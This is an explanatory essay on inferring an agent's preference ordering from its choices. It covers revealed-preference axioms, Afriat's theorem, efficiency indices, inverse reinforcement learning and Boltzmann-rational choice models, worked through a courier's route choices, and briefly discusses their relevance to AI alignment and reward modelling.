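# Inferring an agent's preference ordering from its choices, assuming the agent chooses well

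## The problem: working back from choices to preferences

Inferring preferences from choices means working out how an agent ranks its options from a record of the ones it took. The agent can be a shopper, a commuter, an animal or a computer program. Economists study this problem as revealed preference. Computer scientists study a version of it for behaviour that unfolds over many steps, called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Researchers in both fields usually begin by assuming that the agent chooses well, meaning that it always takes an option it ranks highest, or at least takes better options more often than worse ones.

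### What an observer sees

A courier crosses a city every day by one of four routes. Each route has a known injury rate and duration, written here as (injuries per 10,000 trips, minutes): A (1, 40), B (1, 30), C (2, 20) and D (3, 10). On Monday all four are open, and the courier takes B. On Tuesday roadworks close B, and the courier takes A. On Wednesday roadworks close A and B, and the courier takes C.

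The observer records which options were on offer and which one the courier took. Theorists idealise such data as a choice function, which gives the options the agent would be willing to take from each possible set. Real data are much less complete. Four routes make eleven sets with two or more members, and three days of watching cover three of them. The observer wants to know how the courier ranks the routes, but the data do not contain that ranking.

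To infer the ranking from the choices, the observer needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule that turns an agent's preferences into its choices. The simplest is the optimality model, in which the agent always takes a best option. Under this model, Monday's choice implies that B is at least as good as the other three, Tuesday's that A is at least as good as C and D, and Wednesday's that C is at least as good as D. If there are no ties, the ranking from best to worst is B, A, C, D.

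If the courier always takes the worst route on offer, the same three days give exactly the reverse ranking (D, C, A, B). If the courier picks at random, the record is compatible with any ranking, since a random picker would produce it one time in 24 whatever the courier's preferences. Many more days of the same pattern would make random picking hard to believe, but they would not distinguish a courier who seeks out the best route from one with opposite tastes who seeks out the worst, so the observer has to assume one or the other.

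Nobody knows the true rule by which people's preferences produce their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete account of it would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Researchers therefore use simple rules. Most assume either the optimality model or a noisy version of it, such as the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the agent can take any option but takes better ones more often. Any difference between the assumed rule and how the agent actually chooses is called misspecification, and there is always some when the agent is human.

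Two further assumptions are easy to overlook. The first is that the observer describes the options by the features that matter to the agent. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they mean to heat a house or build one, so an observer may learn little about the person's aims from a ranking of the objects. Describing routes by injuries and minutes leaves out hills and scenery, and the courier may care about both. The second is that the agent and the observer believe the same things about the options. A courier who wrongly thinks that route B has no injuries may take it for a reason the observer would never guess from the true figures.

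### Orderings and the numbers that represent them

Philosophers commonly treat a preference as an agent's comparative evaluation, as in "this agent prefers X to Y." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines it this way. A preference in this sense differs from the impersonal claim that X is better than Y. A preference ordering is a complete and transitive ranking of a set of options by an agent's preferences, with ties allowed.

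Completeness means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A courier who ranks B highest but has no view on how C compares with D has incomplete preferences. This is often harmless, because someone who knows which option is best does not need to rank the rest. Other gaps may be permanent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

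Transitivity means that an agent who prefers B to A and A to C also prefers B to C. The best-known argument for it concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap to a preferred stamp. A dealer can trade the collector from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A for thirty cents, and then start again. But people do break the rule, and not always foolishly. A coffee drinker given 1,000 cups, each with one more grain of sugar than the last, may be indifferent between neighbouring cups because they taste the same, yet clearly prefer the first cup to the last.

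A utility function assigns one number to each option, with higher numbers for preferred options. We can represent the courier's ranking by assigning 4 to B, 3 to A, 2 to C and 1 to D, or by assigning 100, 7, 6 and −50 in the same order. A utility function is ordinal when only the order of its numbers matters. Any complete and transitive ordering of a finite set of options has an ordinal utility function, because we can number the options by rank.

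Cardinal utility also gives meaning to the gaps between the numbers. The usual way to measure them is to offer gambles. Suppose the courier is indifferent between taking A for certain and a draw that assigns B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3. If B has utility 1 and C has utility 0, then A has utility 1/3, so the step from A up to B is twice the step from C up to A. The zero point and the unit remain arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius. Three days of plain route choices contain no gambles, so without further assumptions they support only an ordinal utility.

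### Safety first, or safety at a high price

A courier who ranks the routes B, A, C, D may be putting safety strictly first and comparing travel times only when injury rates tie. A and B are equally safe, so the faster B comes first. C and D come after them because they are more dangerous, with the safer C ahead of D, however fast either is. This is a lexicographic ordering, in which a lower criterion counts only when all higher ones are tied. Dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. In the two-good version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, no amount of the second good can make up for a loss of the first.

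Another possibility is a courier who trades safety against time at a fixed rate and gives each route a single score:

score = −(minutes + w × injuries)

Here w is the number of extra minutes per trip that the courier would accept to avoid one injury per 10,000 trips. The scores for two values of w are:

| Route | Injuries per 10,000 trips | Minutes | Score at w = 15 | Score at w = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
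| A | 1 | 40 | −55 | −65 |
| B | 1 | 30 | −45 | −55 |
| C | 2 | 20 | −50 | −70 |
| D | 3 | 10 | −55 | −85 |

At w = 25, the score ranks the routes B, A, C, D, the same order as the safety-first courier's. At w = 15, it ranks C above A, so the orders differ.

The three days of choices put a lower bound on the weight, w. Monday's choice of B over C requires 30 + w to be less than 20 + 2w, so w is above 10. Comparing B with D gives the same bound, and B beats A whatever the weight. Tuesday's choice of A over C requires 40 + w to be less than 20 + 2w, so w is above 20. Wednesday's choice of C over D only requires w to be above 10, which adds nothing. So every weight above 20 fits all the data, and so does the strict ranking. A weight of 20 is already high, since over 10,000 trips it means spending 200,000 minutes, or about 3,300 hours, to avoid one injury.

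The observer could test further by opening a new route E that takes 60 minutes and causes no injuries. The safety-first courier takes E over B, and so does a courier with w = 35, but a courier with w = 25 stays with B, which scores −55 against −60 for E. Each new route can rule out some weights, but with finitely many routes, a large enough weight will always reproduce the strict ranking, so the data can fit both a strict ranking and a steep trade-off. The observer could distinguish the two conclusively only over unlimited ranges of options, where some lexicographic orderings have no utility function.

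### Choices that unfold over time

A courier rarely settles a whole trip in one decision. There is a choice of street at every junction, and an early turn affects which streets are available later. Researchers usually describe such behaviour with a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five main ingredients:

- States are the situations the agent can be in, such as standing at the junction before the bridge.
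- Actions are what it can do there, such as taking the bridge or the tunnel.
- Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state. The bridge might lead to the far bank nine times in ten and to a closed barrier one time in ten.
- The reward is a number for each step, for instance minus the minutes the step took.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later.

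A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "at this junction, take the bridge with probability 0.8 and the tunnel with probability 0.2". To evaluate a policy π, add up the discounted rewards along a trip and take the average over all the trips that might result. In the notation of Skalse and Abate,

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

where R is the reward for doing action aₜ in state sₜ and arriving in state sₜ₊₁, the sum runs over all steps t from 0 onwards, and E stands for the average. J is a scalar objective, a goal expressed as maximising one number. Ranking every policy by J, the bad ones included, gives the policy order.

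In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for a good policy. In IRL, the observer sees a policy, or a limited number of trips made under it, and looks for the reward. Two rewards can have the same best policy but rank all the others differently, much as w = 15 and w = 25 both put B first but rank A and C differently. Preferences are only partially identifiable when different preferences predict exactly the same choices.

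### Where the question arose

The economist Paul Samuelson raised the question in 1938 as part of the theory of consumers. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a shopper's choices whether a change in prices had left the shopper better off. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) explains the principle that someone who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. More radically, Samuelson also wanted to define preference by choice and so drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis", with its talk of mental states. Economists adopted his method much more readily than this view of preference.

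Another line of work began with choices that look partly random. The economist Daniel McFadden recalled in ACCESS Magazine how he built on work by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce to develop a practical statistical method, now called discrete choice analysis. He applied it to travel in Pittsburgh in 1971. As a harder test, he then tried to forecast demand for BART, the San Francisco area's electric railway, before it opened. In 1987, John Rust extended the approach to people who plan ahead, which brought econometrics to Markov decision processes (MDPs).

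Computer scientists came to the problem from robotics and machine learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out to recover a reward from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. They immediately faced the identification problem, because the observed policy was optimal for a large set of rewards.

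These literatures have since drawn together. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that econometricians and computer scientists independently arrived at closely related formulas for noisy choice over time. The two fields want preferences, and not just a summary of behaviour, for somewhat different reasons. Economists want to predict what people will do under conditions that have never occurred. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied too little to show what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated drivers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to simulate alternatives. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Computer scientists mostly want a reward for training a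 machine. The largest published application, as far as Rawat and Rust know, is close to the courier's problem. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and safety, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

### Why it matters for AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, and preference inference is relevant to it in two ways. The first is learning what people want. Writing a reward by hand is hard even for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, and much harder for human values in general. An AI system can instead try to infer the reward from people's behaviour. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised alignment as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive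 reward according to the human's reward function, but only the human knows that function at the start.

Inferring preferences from choices can also help people learn what an AI system is pursuing. Developers train modern systems rather than writing in their aims line by line, so the aims are uncertain, and the system's choices are one kind of evidence about them. Some philosophers hold that only beings with minds have preferences in the full sense. Even on that view, a machine can behave as if it were choosing according to a ranking, which is enough to start the inference.

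How accurate the inferred preferences must be depends on their use. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong reward can be good enough for imitation if it helps the machine copy the behaviour, but understanding an agent's motives requires the right one. Suppose engineers build dispatch software from the courier's choices over three days and settle on w = 25. As long as the four routes stay the same, the software sends riders where the safety-first courier would go. Then a flood closes B and lengthens A to 60 minutes. The courier still takes A, but the software scores A at −85 and C at −70, so it sends riders down C, which has twice the injury rate.

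## Single choices assumed to be exactly optimal

If the courier always takes a best route, an observer can work out the ranking mechanically. The observer records each menu (the set of options on offer) and the option the courier took, then draws an arrow from that option to every option the courier passed over. Wherever a chain of arrows leads from X to Z, the observer adds a direct arrow from X to Z, a step called taking the transitive closure. If there are no cycles, meaning chains of arrows that lead back to where they began, at least one ranking fits the choices.

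Suppose the courier's week goes slightly differently from before, with route D closed on Monday:

| Day | Menu | Taken | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C | B | B→A, B→C |
| Tuesday | A, C, D | A | A→C, A→D |
| Wednesday | C, D | C | C→D |

The courier never had to choose between B and D. But B→A and A→D form a chain, so the closure adds B→D. Every pair of routes now has an arrow and there are no cycles, so the order is again B, A, C, D.

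On Thursday, roadworks close A and D, and the courier takes C over B. The new arrow, C→B, contradicts Monday's B→C and completes a longer cycle, C→B→A→C. No ranking without ties produces all four choices.

An ordering that allows ties does fit these choices. A courier who is indifferent between A, B and C and likes D least could have made all of them. But allowing ties without restriction makes the method useless, because an agent who is indifferent between all options could choose anything. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) points out that a constant utility function fits every possible set of purchases. To detect an inconsistency, the observer needs some way to tell a strict preference from a tie.

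### Three axioms

The simplest remedy is to assume no ties. Samuelson's original condition, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), then requires that an agent who takes X when Y is available never take Y when X is available, and Thursday's choice violates this requirement.

WARP compares choices two at a time, so it can miss a longer cycle. Suppose another courier takes A from {A, B}, B from {B, C} and C from {A, C}. No two of these choices conflict, but together they form the cycle A→B→C→A. The strong axiom (SARP), which Hendrik Houthakker introduced in 1950, forbids cycles of any length. The generalised axiom (GARP), which Hal Varian named in 1982, allows for ties by forbidding a cycle only if at least one step in it must be a strict preference.

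WARP is enough on its own if the observer sees choices from enough menus. Kenneth Arrow showed in 1959 that when a choice function covers every finite menu, it comes from a complete and transitive ordering exactly when it satisfies WARP. Amartya Sen showed in 1971 that the menus of two and three options are sufficient. The second courier's cyclic choices from pairs don't violate WARP by themselves, but any choice from {A, B, C} would create a violation. Taking A contradicts the choice of C from {A, C}, taking B contradicts the choice of A from {A, B}, and taking C contradicts the choice of B from {B, C}.

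Sen also split WARP into two conditions, which apply to data that list every option the agent would accept. Under property α, an acceptable option stays acceptable when other options are removed from the menu. Under property β, if two options are acceptable on a small menu, adding options cannot make only one of them unacceptable. Thursday's choice violates α, since B was best among A, B and C and should still have been best when A was gone.

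Real records rarely cover so many menus. Four routes make ten pairs and triples, and the courier's four days cover only four of them. The congruence axiom, which Marcel Richter published in 1966, is the exact test for incomplete data like these. As Dziewulski and colleagues describe it, an arrow runs from X to Y if X was acceptable on a menu that included Y, and the arrow is strict if Y was not acceptable on that menu. There is an ordering that ranks exactly the acceptable options as best on every observed menu if and only if no cycle of arrows contains a strict one. The test works for any collection of menus and any kind of option.

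### From shopping records to a utility function

Economists mostly apply these ideas to shopping, where prices help separate strict preferences from ties. A bundle is a list of quantities, one for each good, and p·x is the total cost of bundle x at prices p. When a shopper buys x, they could also have bought any bundle y that cost the same or less (p·y ≤ p·x), so x is at least as good as every such y. If y cost strictly less (p·y < p·x), the shopper could have bought y and spent the change on something more, so the preference for x over y must be strict.

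That last step relies on two assumptions. There must always be a slightly different bundle that the shopper prefers (local non-satiation), and the shop must sell goods in small enough amounts for the shopper to make use of any leftover money. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example where the second assumption fails. A shopper has 3 to spend each day and can buy only whole units. On the first day good 1 costs 3 and good 2 costs 2, and the shopper buys one unit of good 1. On the second day the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys one unit of good 2. These choices violate GARP, but the shopper may be indifferent between the goods and have no use for the leftover money.

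Suppose two goods cost 1 each, and a shopper with 10 to spend buys (4, 6) one day and (6, 4) the next. These choices violate SARP, which treats each purchase as strictly better than everything else the shopper could afford, but they satisfy GARP, which allows the two bundles to be tied. With only two goods, GARP is equivalent to a version of WARP that allows ties, so data that violate GARP but not this version of WARP must involve at least three goods.

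Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP captures everything that utility maximisation implies for a finite shopping record. Let the shopper buy bundle xₜ at prices pₜ on day t. Afriat's theorem says that three statements are equivalent:

- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every day, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of days s and t.
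- There is a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function under which every purchase was a best affordable bundle.

(Concave means, roughly, that the shopper likes mixtures at least as well as extremes.)

In the inequalities, uₜ is the utility of the bundle bought on day t, and λₜ is the value of a little extra money that day. Each inequality limits uₛ, the utility of day s's bundle, to at most uₜ plus the value of whatever extra that bundle would have cost on day t. If it would have cost less, the last term is negative, so uₛ must be lower than uₜ. Since the inequalities are linear in the unknowns, a computer can quickly find a solution or show that none exists.

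A solution gives a utility function directly:

U(x) = the smallest, over all days t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ).

Each day gives an upper bound on the utility of every bundle, and the function assigns each bundle the lowest of its bounds. If a bundle was affordable on day t, the last term for that day is zero or negative, so the bundle's utility is at most uₜ. The inequalities guarantee that xₜ has utility exactly uₜ, so no bundle that was affordable on day t has higher utility than xₜ.

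For example, a shopper spends 10 a day on bread and fruit. On day 1 both cost 1, and the shopper buys 5 of each. On day 2 fruit costs 2, and the shopper buys 6 bread and 2 fruit. The second bundle would have cost 8 on day 1, so the shopper strictly prefers (5, 5) to (6, 2). The first bundle would have cost 15 on day 2, so there is no arrow back. The inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ + 5λ₂. One solution is u₁ = 2, u₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, which gives

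U(bread, fruit) = the smaller of (bread + fruit − 8) and (bread + 2 × fruit − 10).

On day 1 the shopper could afford any bundle with bread + fruit up to 10, so the highest possible utility was 2, which (5, 5) reaches. On day 2 the highest was 0, which (6, 2) reaches.

### What the choices leave open

Many other utility functions fit the same two purchases. For example, the inequalities still hold if u₁ changes from 2 to 4, which changes the −8 in the formula to −6. The first function gives (7, 2) a utility of 1 and (4, 4) a utility of 0, while the second gives them 1 and 2, reversing their ranking. The purchases don't favour either function, because they don't determine how the shopper ranks these two bundles, even when combined with transitivity.

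The same thing happens with menus. Without Tuesday's choice, the first three days show only that the courier prefers B to both A and C, and C to D. Route A could rank second, third or last.

Like the courier's route choices, the purchases support only an ordinal utility. The utility gap between the two purchases is 2 under one function and 4 under the other, so the strength of the preference remains unknown. Prices do give some information about how much fruit would make up for a loss of bread. If utility is smooth, a shopper who buys some of both goods when they cost the same must value one more unit of each equally at that point. But this doesn't show how much the shopper cares about either good.

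Afriat's theorem also applies to strict rankings, such as a shopper's lexicographic ordering with bread first and fruit second. No utility function represents this ordering over all possible bundles. But the ordering is locally non-satiated, so any finite record of the shopper's purchases satisfies GARP, and by the theorem a continuous, concave utility function also fits the record. The courier's choices fitted both a strict ranking and a steep trade-off for much the same reason.

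### Measuring how far choices are from consistent

The GARP test is pass or fail, and one careless purchase can make a shopper fail. Researchers who run the test on people, and lately on language models, therefore want to know how serious a violation is. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) describes Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) as by far the most widely used index for this.

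The index ignores small savings. For a given fraction e between 0 and 1, an arrow runs from a purchase to another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than e times what the shopper spent. Lowering e removes arrows and eventually breaks every cycle. The CCEI is the upper limit of the values of e at which the data satisfy GARP.

Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives an example with two budgets. Multiplied by ten, the quantities are as follows:

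| | Prices | Bundle bought | Amount spent | Cost of the other day's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.5 and 1 | (4, 8) | 10 | 5 |
| Day 2 | 1 and 0.5 | (10, 0) | 10 | 8 |

On each day the bundle not chosen was cheaper, so there is a strict arrow in each direction. Day 1's arrow remains until e falls below 5/10, and day 2's remains until e falls below 8/10. Just under 0.8, only day 1's arrow remains and there is no cycle, so the CCEI is 0.8.

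Many researchers would say that this shopper wastes up to 20 per cent of each budget through inconsistent choices, and *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) uses a reading of this kind. Echenique objects that money is wasted only if the shopper could have reached the same goal for less, and the goal is unclear because no utility function fits these choices exactly. If the goal is just to own the two bundles, the shopper could have bought each on the other day for a total of 13 instead of 20, a saving of 35 per cent.

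Echenique recommends a more careful reading, which goes back to Afriat. At a CCEI of 0.8, there is some utility function under which the shopper could not have done better than the actual purchase on any day while spending 20 per cent less. That seems to me true by definition, but it is much weaker than the claim about waste.

The index can also fail to show who is more consistent. Echenique describes two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each switch between the same two sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Alice is steadier, but both have a CCEI of 0.8.

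The CCEI also has a technical flaw. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, notes that it can equal 1 even when GARP fails, if one bundle costs exactly as much as another. Suppose a shopper buys (5, 5) when both goods cost 1, and (10, 0) when the prices are 2 and 1. On the first day (10, 0) would also have cost 10, and on the second day (5, 5) would have cost 15 against the 20 spent. This violates GARP, but lowering e even slightly below 1 puts (10, 0) over the first day's budget and removes the violation, so the CCEI is still 1. Money pump indices avoid the problem by measuring how much money a trader could extract from the shopper. In the table above, a trader who bought each bundle on the day it was cheaper and sold it to the shopper at the other day's prices would make 7. However, Andrews points out that these indices can jump when the purchases change only slightly.

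### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the agent's goals, values or norms. In one of Sen's examples, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in the bowl, but would have taken it if there had been a second. This breaks WARP and property α, because adding the second apple reverses the guest's choice between the first apple and nothing. But anyone who knows the custom of leaving the last piece for others will find the guest's behavior sensible.

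A menu can also give the agent information about the options on it. In a version of an example that Luce and Raiffa published in 1957, a diner chooses chicken when the restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but switches to steak on learning that it also serves frog's legs. The diner does not want frog's legs, but takes them as a sign that the kitchen can probably cook a good steak.

### Choices and beliefs

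Even when the menu stays the same, a false belief can lead someone to choose what they don't prefer. Romeo kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead, when he could have eloped with her. If choice defined preference, Romeo would prefer death to life with Juliet. Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, concludes that preferences are subjective states that determine choices only together with beliefs. He is criticizing a view that Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer stated in 2008, when they wrote that in the standard approach "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. Hausman thinks this misdescribes what economists do, since their explanations depend on what people believe.

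In a game, the outcome of a player's move also depends on what the other players do. Someone who turns left to meet a friend and someone who turns left to avoid one make the same move, and an observer can tell them apart only by knowing where each expects the friend to be. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists reasonably demanded testable theories but wrongly took this to rule out mentioning mental states.

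The idea that preferences are just patterns in choice behaviour has had a recent revival, which *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) argues against. Besides the argument from belief, philosophers commonly argue that if a preference is only a pattern in someone's choices, it is hard to see how it could cause them. Both arguments target the definition of preference. An observer who treats choices as evidence of preferences can accept both, but has to add an assumption about what the agent believes. In much empirical work that assumption is harmless, because beliefs stay fixed while prices or menus change.

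### Redescribing the options

Defenders of the consistency axioms reply that these examples describe the options badly. For the dinner guest, taking the last apple is a different option from taking an apple and leaving one. A guest who would rather go without than take the last apple, but would rather take an apple and leave one than go without, has an ordinary ordering and breaks no axiom. Likewise, steak from an unknown kitchen differs from steak from a promising one, and Romeo chose death over what he believed was life without Juliet. Describing Romeo's choice this way concedes much of Hausman's argument from belief, since the observer must know what Romeo believed before listing his options.

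The reply works, but it can explain away any contradiction. The courier chose B over C on Monday and C over B on Thursday. The contradiction disappears if the observer calls Monday's option "B with A open" and Thursday's "B with A closed". If the observer labels every route with its menu, the four routes become 28 options, each on only one of the eleven menus. Arrows then never run from one menu to another, so they cannot form a cycle. Every possible pattern of choices passes the test, and no choice helps to predict any other.

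To keep the test meaningful, the observer has to decide which differences matter before looking for cycles. The observer can reasonably let the guest distinguish the last apple from one of several, because people have a reason to care about that. A closed road elsewhere less clearly changes what B is like, though it might if it sends more traffic over B. In both cases the observer is relying on a judgement about the chooser's reasons, which Sen said the axioms require. If there is no sensible redescription, the courier may simply have made a mistake on Thursday, which the optimality model does not allow.

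## Noisy choices: the Boltzmann-rational model

If the courier's choice of C over B on Thursday was a mistake, the observer needs a behavioural model that leaves room for mistakes. The usual candidate is the Boltzmann-rational model, which gives every option on the menu some chance and better options a greater one:

P(x) = exp(βu(x)) / Σ exp(βu(y))

Here P(x) is the probability that the agent takes option x, u(x) is its utility, and the sum runs over every option y on the menu, including x. At β = 0 all options are equally likely. As β grows, the probability of the best option approaches 1. The odds between two options depend only on the difference in their utilities:

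P(x) / P(y) = exp(β(u(x) − u(y)))

Suppose the courier's utilities are the earlier scores, −(minutes + w × injuries), with w = 40 and β = 0.1 per minute. The scores are −80 for A, −70 for B, −100 for C and −130 for D. With all four routes open, the courier takes B on 70 per cent of days, A on 26 per cent, C on 3.5 per cent and D on 0.2 per cent. With only B and C open, the courier takes C about one day in 21, so Thursday's choice is unusual but not a contradiction.

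Psychologists know this formula as the Luce choice rule, economists as multinomial logit and computer scientists as softmax. They derived it from different assumptions, so they give different explanations of what happens when the agent takes a worse option.

### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the formula in 1959 from a condition on choice probabilities. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) states the condition exactly. For any group of menu options that includes x, the probability of choosing x from the whole menu must equal the probability of choosing something in the group from the whole menu, times the probability of choosing x when only the group is on offer. In the example, the courier takes A or B on 96.3 per cent of days when all four routes are open, and takes A on 26.9 per cent of days when only A and B are open.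 Multiplying the two gives 25.9 per cent, the probability that the courier takes A when all four routes are open.

To derive the formula from the axiom, we divide the condition for x by the condition for another option y in the same group. The group's total probability cancels, so the odds of x against y are the same on every menu that contains both. Let v(x) be the odds of x against any fixed reference option r when all options are available. On each menu, the probabilities are proportional to v and add up to 1, so P(x) = v(x) / Σ v(y). Writing v(x) as exp(βu(x)) gives the Boltzmann formula.

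This derivation assumes that every option has a nonzero probability of being chosen. It doesn't depend on what happens in the agent's mind, so a courier who satisfies the axiom could be careless, moody or choosing by rolling dice.

The axiom is also testable. Suppose the observer offers three routes in pairs. Under the formula, the courier is as likely to choose A over B, B over C and C over A as to make the three opposite choices, with a probability of 3.1 per cent for each circle. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm prove that, for any collection of menus, the data fit the formula exactly when a condition of this kind holds for every cycle in the data. Richter's congruence axiom plays a similar role for exact choices. They also show that the observer can compare the utilities of two options only if a chain of menus connects them. If the menus are only {A, B} and {C, D}, the observer cannot tell from the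 choices alone how B compares with C.

### Utility plus random noise

Louis Thurstone, another psychologist, had proposed a mechanism in 1927. The value an agent places on each option fluctuates from one occasion to the next, and the agent takes whichever option has the highest value at that moment. We can write the momentary value of x as βu(x) + ε(x), where ε(x) is random noise. Thurstone gave the noise a normal distribution. The Boltzmann formula comes from independent noise with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)). The calculation is short:

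- The value of option y falls below t with probability exp(−e^(βu(y)) e^(−t)).
- Option x wins with value t if its own value is t and all the others fall below t. Multiplying the density for x by the probabilities for the others gives e^(βu(x)) e^(−t) exp(−S e^(−t)), where S is the sum of exp(βu(y)) over the whole menu.
- Integrating over all values of t gives exp(βu(x)) / S, which is the formula.

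Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, worked out how far choices can confirm the Gumbel assumption. If the agent only chooses between two options, some other kinds of independent noise give exactly the same choice probabilities as Gumbel noise, and normal noise gives nearly the same ones. If it also chooses from sets of three, only Gumbel noise fits Luce's axiom.

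In this account the agent always takes the option it values most at the time. The randomness can come from anything the observer leaves out of u. For example, the courier may have had a letter to post on route C on Thursday. Rawat and Rust explain that econometricians reconcile optimal behaviour with random-looking data by assuming that the agent knows things the observer does not. McFadden (1976) points out in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that the mathematics is the same for a population of people with fixed but different tastes who each choose once.

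In this account, β also determines the size of the noise. According to *The Multinomial Logit Model*, noise measured in the units of u has variance π²/(6β²). At β = 0.1 per minute, the noise for each route has a standard deviation of about 13 minutes.

### Maximum entropy

A third derivation starts from the observer's limited knowledge of the agent. The entropy of a set of probabilities, H = −Σ P(x) ln P(x), measures how spread out they are. It is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Suppose the observer knows only the average utility that the agent achieves. Many choice rules would produce that average, and picking the one with the highest entropy means assuming the least beyond it.

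To find it, maximise H while holding the average utility fixed and making the probabilities sum to 1. With β as the multiplier on the first constraint and λ on the second, every option must satisfy

−ln P(x) − 1 + βu(x) + λ = 0,

so P(x) is proportional to exp(βu(x)). Physicists use the same calculation to find how likely a system is to be in each of its energy states, which is where the name Boltzmann and the term "inverse temperature" come from.

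On this reading, the formula describes the observer's ignorance and does not explain the agent's behaviour. But the same probabilities describe an agent that maximises its average utility plus H/β, and so gives up some utility to make its choices more varied. Engineers sometimes design agents this way. Rawat and Rust describe a learning algorithm that adds an entropy term to the reward so that the machine keeps trying every action.

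We cannot tell from choice frequencies which account is true, but the difference can matter a good deal. Software acting for the courier should respect Thursday's choice if there was a letter to post and override it if the courier was half asleep.

### Two options: the Bradley–Terry model

With only two options, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(βu(x)) leaves

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y)))).

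Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Developers now use it to train language models from human feedback. Annotators read a prompt and two responses and pick the better response. The developers then train a reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to each response, to make the annotators' picks as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. If one response gets a reward 1 higher than another, the formula predicts that annotators will prefer it 73 per cent of the time. Developers can leave out β because scaling all the rewards has the same effect.

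Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, note that Direct Preference Optimization, a popular method that trains the language model without a separate reward model, makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption. They think developers waste information by reducing everything to pairs. For InstructGPT, for instance, annotators ranked several responses to each prompt, and the developers then split each ranking into all its pairs. Tang and Feng apply choice models to the best pick, or the top few, from a larger set. Their methods beat the pairwise alternatives on three open language models, but the version they single out for strong results replaces the Boltzmann formula with a model based on distances between rankings.

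### Estimating the courier's trade-off

Suppose the observer logs many days on which only two routes were open. The courier took B over A on 73 per cent of such days, and A over C on 88 per cent. Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the formula into an equation that is easy to solve:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β × (difference in score)

Routes A and B are equally safe and differ by 10 minutes, and ln(0.73/0.27) is about 1, so 10β = 1 and β = 0.1 per minute. A's score exceeds C's by w − 20, and ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2, so 0.1 × (w − 20) = 2 and w = 40. The courier would therefore accept 40 extra minutes per trip to avoid one injury per 10,000 trips.

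Two unknowns can nearly always be chosen to fit two frequencies, so the model has not yet been tested. It does make a new prediction about the choice between A and D. A's score is higher by 2w − 30 = 50, so the courier should take A about 99 per cent of the time. If the courier took D one day in ten, either the formula or the score would be wrong.

Under the optimality model, the same courier's choices showed only that w was above 20, because a courier who always takes the better route would choose A over C every time, whether w was 21 or 400. A noisy courier errs more often when the two routes are close in value, so the error rate measures the gap between them. The observer can use the 10-minute difference between A and B to convert error rates into minutes.

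The estimates need a lot of data. If the 73 per cent comes from 100 days, the true rate could easily be from 64 to 82 per cent. Then β could be from 0.06 to 0.15, and w from 33 to 54, even if the 88 per cent is exactly right.

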